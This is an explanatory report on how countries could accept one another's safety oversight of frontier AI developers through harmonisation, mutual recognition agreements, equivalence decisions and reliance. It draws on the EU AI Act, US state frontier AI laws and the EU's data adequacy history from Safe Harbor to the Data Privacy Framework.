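# Mutual recognition and equivalence decisions for AI safety oversight across borders

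## What does it mean for one country to accept another's safety oversight?

Mutual recognition and equivalence are legal arrangements through which one country accepts safety checks made in another. Governments use them for telecoms equipment, medicines factories, stock exchanges and personal data. In advanced AI, a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and each can sell the same model in many countries. Countries that write safety rules for these models face the same choice when one is on sale there. They can do their own audit of the developer, or accept an audit that satisfied the authorities where the developer is based.

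The home regulator is the authority of the country where a developer is based. The host regulator is the authority of another country where people buy or use the developer's product. The same authority can be the home regulator for its own country's developers and the host regulator for foreign ones.

The simplest option for a host country is to accept none of another country's oversight. IOSCO (2015), the international organisation of securities commissions, calls this national treatment: a foreign firm needs the same licence and has the same continuing duties as a domestic one, regardless of how well its home country supervises it. The host keeps direct oversight of everyone in its market, and local firms cannot complain that foreign firms face lighter rules. Under every other arrangement, the host gives up some of that direct oversight, to varying degrees.

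### What there is to accept in AI safety

A safety certificate for a kettle records that one design passed one set of tests. Oversight of a frontier AI developer produces more varied evidence, some of which a foreign regulator can use more easily than the rest.

The starting document is usually the developer's risk framework, a written policy that names the capabilities the company considers dangerous, sets the threshold at which each one requires action, and commits the company to particular precautions at that threshold. Anyone can read a published framework, but judging whether its thresholds are sensible and whether the company keeps to them takes expertise and access.

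Much of the evidence comes from tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network on its own. Each result holds for one version of the model under one set of conditions, including whether the safeguards were on, what tools the model had, and how hard the testers tried. A foreign regulator learns little from a pass without these details.

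Security measures protect a model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy to run the model. Inspectors check these measures at the company's offices and data centres, so one good inspection could in principle serve every country where the model is sold.

Developers send incident reports after something has gone wrong. These reports become less useful within days, so accepting another country's oversight of incidents means relying on the home regulator to share the reports quickly.

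Finally, in an outside audit, an independent organisation examines whether the developer did what its framework and the law require. The audit may cover everything above. It ends in a signed opinion, which makes it the closest thing in AI safety to a product certificate.

Larch, a hypothetical company, has its staff and computers in country A and sells one model in A, B and C. A and B both require an outside audit before release, but only B's law also requires a test of whether the model can help with attacks on power grids. C has a safety law too, but its regulator has a dozen employees, none of whom has ever tested a frontier model. Under national treatment, Larch goes through three separate examinations, and each regulator can stop the release only in its own country.

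### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the host accepts | Reciprocal? | Can one side end it? | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation | The same written rules | Yes | Yes, by changing its law, unless a treaty binds it | Every developer in the participating countries |
| Mutual recognition agreement | Test results and certificates | Yes | Only on the treaty's terms | The products and assessment bodies that the treaty names |
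| Equivalence or adequacy decision | A whole foreign regime of rules and supervision | Sometimes | Yes, the side that made the decision | Usually a whole country, sometimes one firm |
| Reliance | A single finding, such as a test report | Not necessarily | Yes, case by case | Usually one product of one firm |

The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), defines harmonisation as a process that makes the technical requirements of several authorities uniform. Suppose A, B and C adopt one text that includes the power-grid test. Larch now writes one framework and runs one set of tests. But sharing a rulebook does not oblige any country to accept another's verdict. B's regulator can still send its own auditors and reach a different view from A's regulator on the same evidence, so all three regulators still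 check, and each can still stop a release in its own country.

The EU has gone further for goods such as medical devices. It sets common rules and requires member states to accept one another's approvals, so a device with the CE mark can be sold in all 27.

In a more ambitious form of mutual recognition, countries keep different rules and each admits whatever is lawful in the other. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans 2016), an OECD working paper, found only two examples for goods, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both rest on unusually deep economic integration and common institutions. The phrase "mutual recognition" often suggests this strong form, but most treaties with that name are more limited.

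A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) covers conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets legal requirements. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, each side recognises that particular bodies in the other country are competent to test products against the importing country's rules. Neither side changes its rules or lowers its aims. The treaty names the bodies, sets the conditions for reciprocal acceptance and creates a joint committee for disputes, according to *Mutual recognition agreements*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

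Under a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) between A and B, an audit firm in A learns B's law and tests Larch against it, including the rules on power grids. B's regulator accepts the certificate without repeating the work. Larch must still satisfy two sets of rules, but it deals with one team of auditors. The firm in A can block a release in B by refusing to issue a certificate. If B's regulator doubts a certificate, it can take the matter to the joint committee, or refuse the certificate if the treaty has a safeguard clause, which lets a state stop accepting foreign approvals when it sees a danger. C has not signed and still checks Larch itself. A also agrees to accept certificates from B's auditors, but this does little for B's industry if B has no frontier developers.

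Correia de Brito and colleagues note that mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) between governments cover only products that must pass a third-party check before sale. Where the law allows an AI developer to assess itself, no outside body issues a certificate for the other country to recognise. Recital 127 of the EU's AI Act instructs the Commission to pursue MRAs with other countries, within that limit.

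In an equivalence decision, one jurisdiction examines another's rules and supervision, finds that they achieve comparable results, and lets its own authorities rely on them. The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) describes such a decision as unilateral and discretionary. The foreign regime need not be identical to the EU's, but it must fully achieve the same outcomes. The EU's version for personal data is the adequacy decision. Spatti's *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* (2026) adds a condition from finance that matters for AI. The foreign country must have binding rules and a supervisor that enforces them, so voluntary codes and industry self-regulation do not qualify.

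B's government studies A's statute, the size and skill of A's regulator, and its enforcement record, then decides whether A's regime reaches the same result without the power-grid test. If it doubts that, it can recognise A's regime for everything else and keep enforcing the test itself, much as the European Commission can grant equivalence in part, for a limited time or on conditions. For the duties the decision covers, Larch and every other developer in A then answer only to A's regulator.

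A's regulator can now stop the release in B, while B's regulator keeps that power only if B's law reserves it. Otherwise, B's remedy is to withdraw its decision to accept A's oversight, which would affect all of A's developers because of one developer's fault. Spatti distinguishes country-level recognition from firm-level recognition, and B could use the firm-level kind to admit only Larch. That would let B respond to individual companies, but it would have to assess each one separately.

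Withdrawing recognition is legally easy, at least in EU practice. According to Spatti, a foreign country that loses its status in finance or data protection cannot challenge the loss in court. A country that meets the criteria also has no right to a decision. Only some EU financial laws formally require reciprocity, although in practice the EU often grants access to countries that grant it in return.

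Reliance is the least demanding arrangement for the two countries. Under the IMDRF definition, a regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment but remains independent, responsible and accountable for its own decision. C's small regulator would ask Larch for the report of the tests done in A and read it. It might add a question specific to C, such as whether the model's safeguards hold in C's main language, and then it would allow or refuse the release. A's regulator would have done most of the checking. No treaty is necessary. IMDRF points out that a regulator can often rely on foreign work without the other authority's active participation, using what that authority publishes and what the manufacturer hands over.

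Singapore's device regulator, one of the playbook's examples, offers a shorter review to devices that a recognised foreign authority has already approved. The applicant must supply proof of that approval, and the intended use must be essentially the same as the approved one. The regulator can ask for more information and makes the final decision. Requiring sameness would cause trouble in AI. If Larch retrains its model every few weeks, gives it new tools or uses different safeguards for customers in C, the report from A does not describe the product that C's citizens use. C would need a rule for how far a product can differ from the one assessed before A's findings stop applying.

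A second limit is that a country cannot rely on checks the home country does not make. The playbook describes a regulator that relies on a foreign counterpart only for moderate- and high-risk devices, because the counterpart exempts low-risk ones from registration and so never examines them. Similarly, C cannot rely on A for a finding on power grids, because A's law does not require one.

### Why accept, and why hesitate

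The plainest reason to accept another country's oversight is to avoid duplicate work. Three audits of Larch would go through largely the same records and interview the same engineers. It is harder to establish how much money acceptance saves, even for ordinary goods. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that little is known about what conformity assessment costs with and without an MRA. They also argue that most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between rules, which a traditional MRA does not change. An equivalence decision would save Larch more than an MRA because it removes the second set of rules as well as the second audit.

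The shortage of people is probably the better argument for reliance. IMDRF reports that regulators, industry and assessment bodies all have increasingly constrained resources in medical device regulation, a field far older than AI safety. Its members' response includes a programme in which a recognised organisation audits a device maker once and several countries' authorities use the report. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and A, B and C would be recruiting from the same pool. If each country insists on its own team, all three audits will probably be weak. If C doesn't rely on another country's audit, it may realistically have no check at all.

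Repeating an audit in each country also makes secrets harder to protect. A serious audit of Larch could require access to the model without its safeguards, to its security design, and to test questions that would help an attacker. Each additional authority that holds this material is another place it can leak from. IMDRF tells regulators to look first at what is public and to share only what is needed for a decision. If B can accept A's conclusion, with enough of the reasoning to judge it, fewer authorities need to hold the most dangerous material.

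The basic worry about recognition is that the host country depends on checks it did not make. If A's auditors miss a dangerous capability, or A's regulator passes a company that A's government wants to succeed, people in B bear part of the harm even though no one in B checked. The preamble to the EU–US treaty on conformity assessment, the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, accordingly makes recognition conditional on "confidence in the continued reliability" of the other side's work. Repeating an audit wastes effort if the first one was sound, but it can catch the error if the first one was not.

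Acceptance can also spread a single mistake. If B accepts A's verdict and C then relies on B's, C appears to have the support of two foreign assessments but has only one. A consultation draft of WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020) warned against this and advised regulators to go back to the original assessment. Under the draft, a relying authority must also keep enough expertise to use foreign findings critically, which is difficult for C if it relied on foreign assessments because it lacked experts.

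An equivalence finding can also become outdated. The European Commission acknowledges that relying on an outdated finding may bring new risks into the EU's financial system, so it monitors recognised countries. Spatti observes that the EU's securities authority, which follows developments in those countries, cannot use that role to inspect, demand documents or impose penalties there, so the last resort is to revoke the decision. Revocation still protects the host country from a continuing service such as clearing trades, but it may come too late for AI. If Larch has published its model's weights, or a thief has copied them, the model will keep running on computers in B even if B withdraws its acceptance immediately.

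## Do any AI laws let another regime's oversight count?

The AI laws that governments had adopted by late 2026 gave regulators very little of the legal basis they need to accept foreign oversight. The EU's AI Act lets foreign testing bodies certify some AI products if the EU has an agreement with their country. California, New York and Illinois let a developer follow a federal standard in place of some state rules. None of these four laws has a clause that accepts a foreign regulator's supervision of a frontier developer as compliance.

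Developers cannot avoid the overlap by choosing where to base themselves. The AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the scope clause in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission is therefore the host regulator for most leading frontier developers, which are American or Chinese.

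### Foreign certifiers under the AI Act

In EU product law, a notified body is an organisation, often a private company, authorised to check products against EU requirements. Article 39 of the AI Act lets organisations outside the EU do this work. The European Commission's *Article 39* page, which reproduces the act as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two conditions. The EU must have concluded an agreement with the country where the organisation is established. The organisation must also either meet Article 31, which sets requirements such as independence and competence for notified bodies inside the EU, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

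Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a Canadian certifier could keep its own country's rules on staffing and conflicts of interest if the EU found them as strict as Article 31. But the certifier would still assess each product against the AI Act, not Canadian law, so Article 39 provides for a traditional mutual recognition agreement. Any supervision by Canada's own regulator would have no legal effect in the EU.

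Recital 127, part of the act's non-binding preamble, presents such agreements as a way to honour the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. In the version the European Commission reproduces, the recital is a little narrower than the article because it mentions only certifiers that meet the act's own requirements.

None of the EU's mutual recognition agreements for products appears to cover AI yet. The EU negotiated them before the AI Act existed, and each applies only to the sectors it names. A foreign certifier that can approve radio equipment under one of them could not approve AI systems without a new chapter or a new treaty.

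Even with that treaty, the certifier would have little to do. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, mapped the act's procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Only AI systems the act classes as high-risk need a conformity assessment, and for many of those the company that built the system does the assessment itself. The table follows their mapping and the original wording of Article 43, parts of which an amending law changed in July 2026.

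| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Could a foreign body do it under an Article 39 agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the company has fully applied EU standards | The company or a notified body, as the company chooses | Yes, if the company chooses a notified body |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the company applied only part of them | A notified body | Yes |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, where the procedure calls for a notified body | A public market surveillance authority | No |
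| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The company | No, because there is no outside check |
| Products under certain EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | Yes, if the agreement covers both the product and its AI |
| Vehicles | Nobody, under the AI Act | No |

Some of the AI uses that worry people most, in hiring, education and infrastructure, require only self-assessment. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to them by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), the July amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges that both the technical standards and the national systems for conformity assessment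 are late. Certifiers abroad would add capacity that the EU lacks, which gives it a practical reason to sign agreements under Article 39.

Under the product route, AI in a toy or a medical device counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside check, so whether anyone examines the AI depends on the product's ordinary hazards. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this approach does not properly account for risks specific to AI. A foreign certifier would follow the same procedure and so miss the same risks.

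Switzerland has faced this problem sooner than most countries. Its agreement with the EU lets Swiss certifiers approve many kinds of product for the EU market because Swiss product rules match the EU's. The AI Act adds requirements for some of those products, and Swiss law has no equivalent. If Switzerland adopted similar rules, it could ask the EU to add AI to the agreement, and Swiss manufacturers could keep using Swiss certifiers. But it would be adopting a large law that it had no vote on, much of it unrelated to product trade. In February 2025 the Swiss government instead decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to amend Swiss law mainly sector by sector. Unless Switzerland and the EU agree otherwise, a Swiss manufacturer whose product needs an outside check on its AI will have to use a notified body in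 the EU.

In 2026, EU lawmakers added an equivalence clause to the AI Act, but it covers only other EU laws. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission can exempt a product from particular AI Act requirements when the EU law on that product already gives the same protection. The Commission must specify the products, requirements and conditions, and overall protection must not fall. The EU has not adopted a clause for foreign regimes, though one could take the same form, covering one duty at a time.

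### General-purpose models

Article 39 would not help Larch, the hypothetical developer from the previous section. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which has no counterpart to Article 39 and creates no certificate for another country to issue. The Commission supervises the developers of these models directly through its AI Office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the act does not require outside evaluation of these models.

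Under Article 53, a developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", the act's category for the most capable ones, to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

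Article 53(4) gives a developer three ways to show that it complies. It can follow an EU-approved code of practice until a European standard replaces the code. Once a standard exists, the law presumes that any developer meeting it complies. A developer that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The same wording appears in Article 55(2) for models with systemic risk.

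Most of the leading American developers signed the code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means.

A company outside the code could submit a foreign audit, since neither article restricts where evidence of alternative means can come from. Suppose a developer sent the Commission the independent audit that Illinois will require of large developers every year from 2028. The Illinois law concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's list of risks also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to CSIS. The audit could be good evidence of how the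 developer manages the risk of biological weapons but no evidence of how it manages the risk of manipulation. The developer would have to match each finding to an EU duty and supply any missing evidence itself.

A favourable report from the developer's home regulator could go into the same file, but the act gives it no special standing. The Commission would weigh it on its merits before deciding. This is the weakest form of reliance, because the developer chooses which foreign documents to submit and has an incentive to leave out critical ones. The Commission can partly remedy this, since developers must cooperate with it and Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. An Illinois audit would be hard to hide because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the Commission could then ask for the full version.

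Foreign evidence might also affect whether the Commission tests a model itself. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. A thorough audit from Larch's home country could make that information sufficient and so spare Larch an evaluation. But the limit does not apply when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk across the EU, for example after an alert from the act's panel of scientific advisers, so it could still evaluate Larch's model in that case.

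Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which it adopted in July 2026, the Commission can select experts through an open call, from the scientific panel, or through the EU's procurement procedures. The articles on experts do not mention foreign regulators or AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They also contain no nationality rule, although an individual call could add one. In principle, then, the Commission could appoint a specialist from a foreign institute.

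The independence test would make such an appointment awkward. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the expert had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Government testers usually get access to unreleased models by agreement with the companies. CSIS reports that the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI gained its experience through these agreements, but they might count against its staff. The only other listed factor is any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission. No factor covers ties to a government that wants its own developer to succeed, which would be the larger worry with an expert from the developer's home state.

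An expert who passed the test would still be doing new work for the Commission, using access that the Commission had obtained. Under the regulation, that access can include the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, then even before opening formal proceedings the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding. It does not have to wait for the developer's home regulator. The EU has therefore kept its own power to stop a release, and any use it makes of foreign oversight is optional.

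### Federal standards in state law

American states have gone further than the EU by including equivalence clauses in their laws on frontier developers, though these clauses cover only federal rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026. All three place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

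Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, describes a procedure they share. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements match or exceed the state's. A developer files a declaration that it will follow the federal document. The state then deems the developer compliant with the corresponding state duty as long as it meets the federal one. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates state law.

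In California, the federal document's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California, so a developer could send its incident reports only to a federal agency, and the state would depend on that agency to pass them on. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the New York clause, which has the same conditions.

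These clauses differ from an ordinary equivalence decision in who punishes breaches. When the EU finds a foreign financial regime equivalent, the foreign supervisor enforces the rules. A state that designates a federal standard uses the federal text but keeps its own power to punish breaches, even if the federal agency does nothing. New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, after an amendment that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes. A host country that trusted another country's rules but doubted its will to enforce them could adopt the same design.

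The state clauses also accept guidance documents, which are not normally binding, whereas EU equivalence in finance excludes voluntary codes. A voluntary federal standard becomes enforceable under these clauses once the state has designated it and a developer has declared that it will comply. This matters because much US federal work on frontier AI consists of voluntary agreements.

The clauses in California's and New York's laws cover only incident reports. A developer must still publish a safety framework under each state's law, even if a federal rule required the same document. Neither state requires an outside audit, so there is no state audit duty for a federal one to replace. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and CSIS reports that legislators removed a similar duty from New York's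 RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

Illinois kept the audit requirement, so its clause covers incident reporting, the mitigation of catastrophic risk and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's office "may" designate a federal standard, while the Illinois agency (the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security) "shall" do so.

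A federal audit regime would have to match specific requirements to count as equivalent. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that the first chamber passed, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs experience with experts in frontier model safety and must get all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's signed report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, where and why it deviated, how its internal controls work, and which methods and information the auditor used.

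Illinois gets a redacted copy of the report, so its agency would know less about the developer than the auditor does, and possibly less than the European Commission would if it demanded the full report.

The engrossed text does not require an American auditor. One firm could inspect a developer once and write two reports, one on compliance with Illinois law and one for the Commission's file. That would avoid much of the duplicate work without a treaty or an equivalence decision. National security rules could still prevent this. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A similar directive could exclude both a foreign auditor and the Commission's evaluators.

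By September 2026 the states had apparently made no designations. That month's Morrison Foerster comparison describes designation as a future step and notes that Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law. New York and Illinois had little reason to hurry, since enforcement in New York begins in January 2027 and the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

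The first designation will require deciding what "substantially equivalent" means, and the three states may not agree. Illinois and New York give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's deadlines vary with severity. A federal rule that allowed a week might qualify in one state but not the others.

Congress can override state law, and the Trump administration has pressed it to do so. This gave the three legislatures a reason to defer to equivalent federal rules. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses may help the state laws survive, because a law that already gives way to an equivalent federal rule is less likely to conflict with one, so courts are less likely to find that federal law has displaced it. Foreign governments cannot override state law, so this reason does not extend to EU or UK rules. The clauses are evidence that legislators can write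 an equivalence test for frontier AI, but only weak evidence that they would trust a foreign regulator to meet it.

If a state did apply the same test to EU law, the answer would vary by duty. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law, so EU rules on risk assessment might well pass as equivalent or stricter. EU law would probably fail on audits, since the AI Act requires none. If the Commission assessed Illinois law, it would find a stronger audit requirement but a narrower list of risks.

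### Credit for signing the EU's code

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before California's legislature, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. California enacted SB 53 the next month. The law includes a clause for federal incident-reporting rules but gives no credit for signing the EU code.

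Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which is separate from the law the state adopted in 2026, resembles the OpenAI proposal. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that killed or seriously injured 100 people, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that had already produced a substantially similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's similar framework.

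The EU option in SB 3444 requires only a promise from the developer, not a finding by the Commission that the developer has kept it. Illinois would therefore be recognising a foreign rulebook without any foreign supervision. The state would also struggle to learn of a breach, because the Commission must keep what it collects from developers under Articles 53 and 55 confidential and the bill creates no channel for it to warn Illinois. People in Illinois could lose a claim for damages because of a commitment a developer made in Europe that nobody in their state could check.

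## What have the EU's equivalence decisions on data and finance shown?

Since 2000 the European Commission has decided which other countries protect personal data well enough for Europeans' data to go there freely. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 it began making similar decisions about foreign financial supervision. In both fields the EU accepts a foreign regime without examining each company itself. The EU's highest court has struck down two data decisions covering the United States, and a challenge to the third was still before the court in November 2026.

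### How an adequacy decision works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, since a company could otherwise escape the law by moving its files abroad. A company may send data under a standard contract whose terms the European Commission has set, but it must then do the legal work itself. Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025), in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?*, report that companies use these contracts more than any other route but would prefer an adequacy decision. Once the Commission adopts an adequacy decision for a country, companies can send data there as they would between two EU countries.

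Article 45 of the GDPR, in the chapter *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, requires the Commission to assess:

- the country's laws and how it applies them, including its respect for human rights, the access that police and security services have to data, and the remedies open to people whose data arrive there
- whether the country has an independent supervisor that works effectively, has adequate enforcement powers and cooperates with EU authorities
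- the country's international commitments, especially on data protection.

A data adequacy decision can cover a whole country, one territory or one sector. Canada's applies only to commercial organisations. *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII* (Saluste, 2025) counts 15 jurisdictions with a decision, among them Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the Isle of Man.

The GDPR leaves negotiations over adequacy decisions almost unregulated. In practice, the Commission and the foreign government first agree in detailed talks on what the foreign side will change, and only then does the formal procedure begin. For the current US decision, President Joe Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced an agreement in principle in March 2022, and the Commission finished its draft that December. Saluste learned from interviews with Commission officials that they can combine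 an adequacy decision with other safeguards, such as standard contract terms, when a country's own law falls short. This option is not clear from the GDPR's text, and apparently only governments that have held adequacy talks have heard about it, so a government that has never applied may underestimate its chances.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives a non-binding opinion on the Commission's draft. A committee of member-state representatives then votes. According to Lynskey and colleagues, this committee can apparently only accept or reject the text, and it has never rejected a draft.

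After adoption, the Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, it must repeal, amend or suspend the decision to the extent necessary. The same committee votes on this, although the Commission can act immediately in an emergency. The change is not retroactive, and companies can use standard contracts instead. The Commission must also consult the country about how to fix the problem.

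Some decisions have an expiry date too. The two 2021 decisions on the UK were due to expire in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *EU proposes renewal of UK data protection ‘adequacy’ decisions* describes the Commission's proposal to renew them for six years, made after it reviewed a new UK law that departs from the GDPR in some areas. An expiry date means the Commission has to justify continuing a decision, which would otherwise stay in place until somebody made the case for ending it.

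### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

In July 2000 the Commission decided that American companies would protect data adequately if they joined Safe Harbor, a voluntary set of privacy principles from the US Department of Commerce. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much data American intelligence services were collecting. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection authority because Facebook's Irish subsidiary sent his data to servers in the United States. He argued that US law and practice did not protect the data from government surveillance. The Irish authority rejected the complaint, chiefly because the Commission had already found US protection adequate. An Irish court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a Commission decision prevented a national authority from investigating.

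The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in October 2015, in the case known as Schrems I. Its press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission’s US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015), sets out the reasoning. National authorities must be able to examine complaints about data transfers with complete independence, although only the Court of Justice can annul a Commission decision. The court also defined adequacy, which the legislation had left open. A foreign country must in fact provide protection of fundamental rights "essentially equivalent", though not necessarily identical, to the EU's, through its domestic law or international commitments. Lynskey and colleagues explain that the test applies to practice as well as written rules, and that the Commission must check periodically that the country still meets it. Because fundamental rights are at stake, the Commission has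 less discretion than usual and judges review its decisions strictly.

The Commission had examined the Safe Harbor principles but had not established that the United States as a country provided the required protection. The principles bound only the companies that had joined, not American public authorities. When the principles conflicted with US national security requirements, companies had to disregard the principles without limit. The Commission itself had reported in 2013 that the authorities could use Europeans' data beyond what was strictly necessary for national security, and that the people concerned had no legal way to see, correct or erase the data. The court said it did not need to decide whether the principles themselves were good enough.

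Many companies switched to standard contracts while the Commission negotiated a replacement. In 2016 it adopted Privacy Shield, which created an Ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Schrems reformulated his complaint, and this time the Irish authority took it to court. In July 2020 the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield with immediate effect (Schrems II). It found that the relevant US law set no limits on the power to run foreign surveillance programmes, and that Europeans could not bring certain claims in American courts. The Ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the court considered the office insufficiently independent and doubted that its decisions bound the intelligence services.

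The law firm WilmerHale, in *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), attributes both annulments to US surveillance practices that fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress. Neither deal failed because company promises were weak, so a regulator who had audited every Safe Harbor member and found perfect compliance would still have missed the problem.

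Critics objected that the court was asking more of the United States than of Europe. Lynskey and colleagues cite, among others, Propp and Swire, two American academics who pointed out that EU member states' own national security work largely escapes EU supervision. The objection has force as a complaint about fairness, but it does less to show that the data were safe in the United States.

Annulment also did not stop the transfers quickly. Standard contracts remained valid, but a company using them now had to assess the foreign country's law. Meta went on sending data to the United States. In May 2023, almost three years after Schrems II, the Irish authority fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend the transfers. The Commission adopted the third US decision in July, before that deadline, and Meta said it would rely on the new decision.

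### The Data Privacy Framework

The third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, answered the court's two criticisms of surveillance. In October 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which required American intelligence agencies to respect necessity and proportionality. The arrangement also included a Data Protection Review Court, which can hear Europeans' complaints. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, points out that the review court is part of the US Justice Department, despite its name. The group has opposed the framework throughout. Private companies still join voluntarily and answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The European Parliament advised against the decision, but its advice was not binding.

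Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the framework. It dismissed his case in September 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) records the holdings that he is contesting:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not undermine its independence.
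- The review court can rest on an executive order, as long as the text contains sufficient safeguards of independence and impartiality.
- Intelligence agencies do not need advance permission from an independent body for bulk collection, if judges can review it afterwards.
- The US president may update the list of purposes for bulk collection, even secretly, without making the framework inadequate.

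The second holding matters well beyond data protection, because a president can revoke an executive order at any time. If the Court of Justice upholds the General Court on this point, a foreign government could qualify for recognition with protections that its next leader can cancel.

Latombe's case was also limited because the General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023, leaving aside the Trump administration's later actions. In January 2025 the White House moved against the Democratic members of the US privacy oversight board, and in March President Trump dismissed the two Democratic FTC commissioners, according to Biometric Update, an industry news site. The board was meant to oversee government agencies, and the FTC was meant to oversee companies. In *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (November 2025), Nash judged that the framework remained politically fragile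 and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

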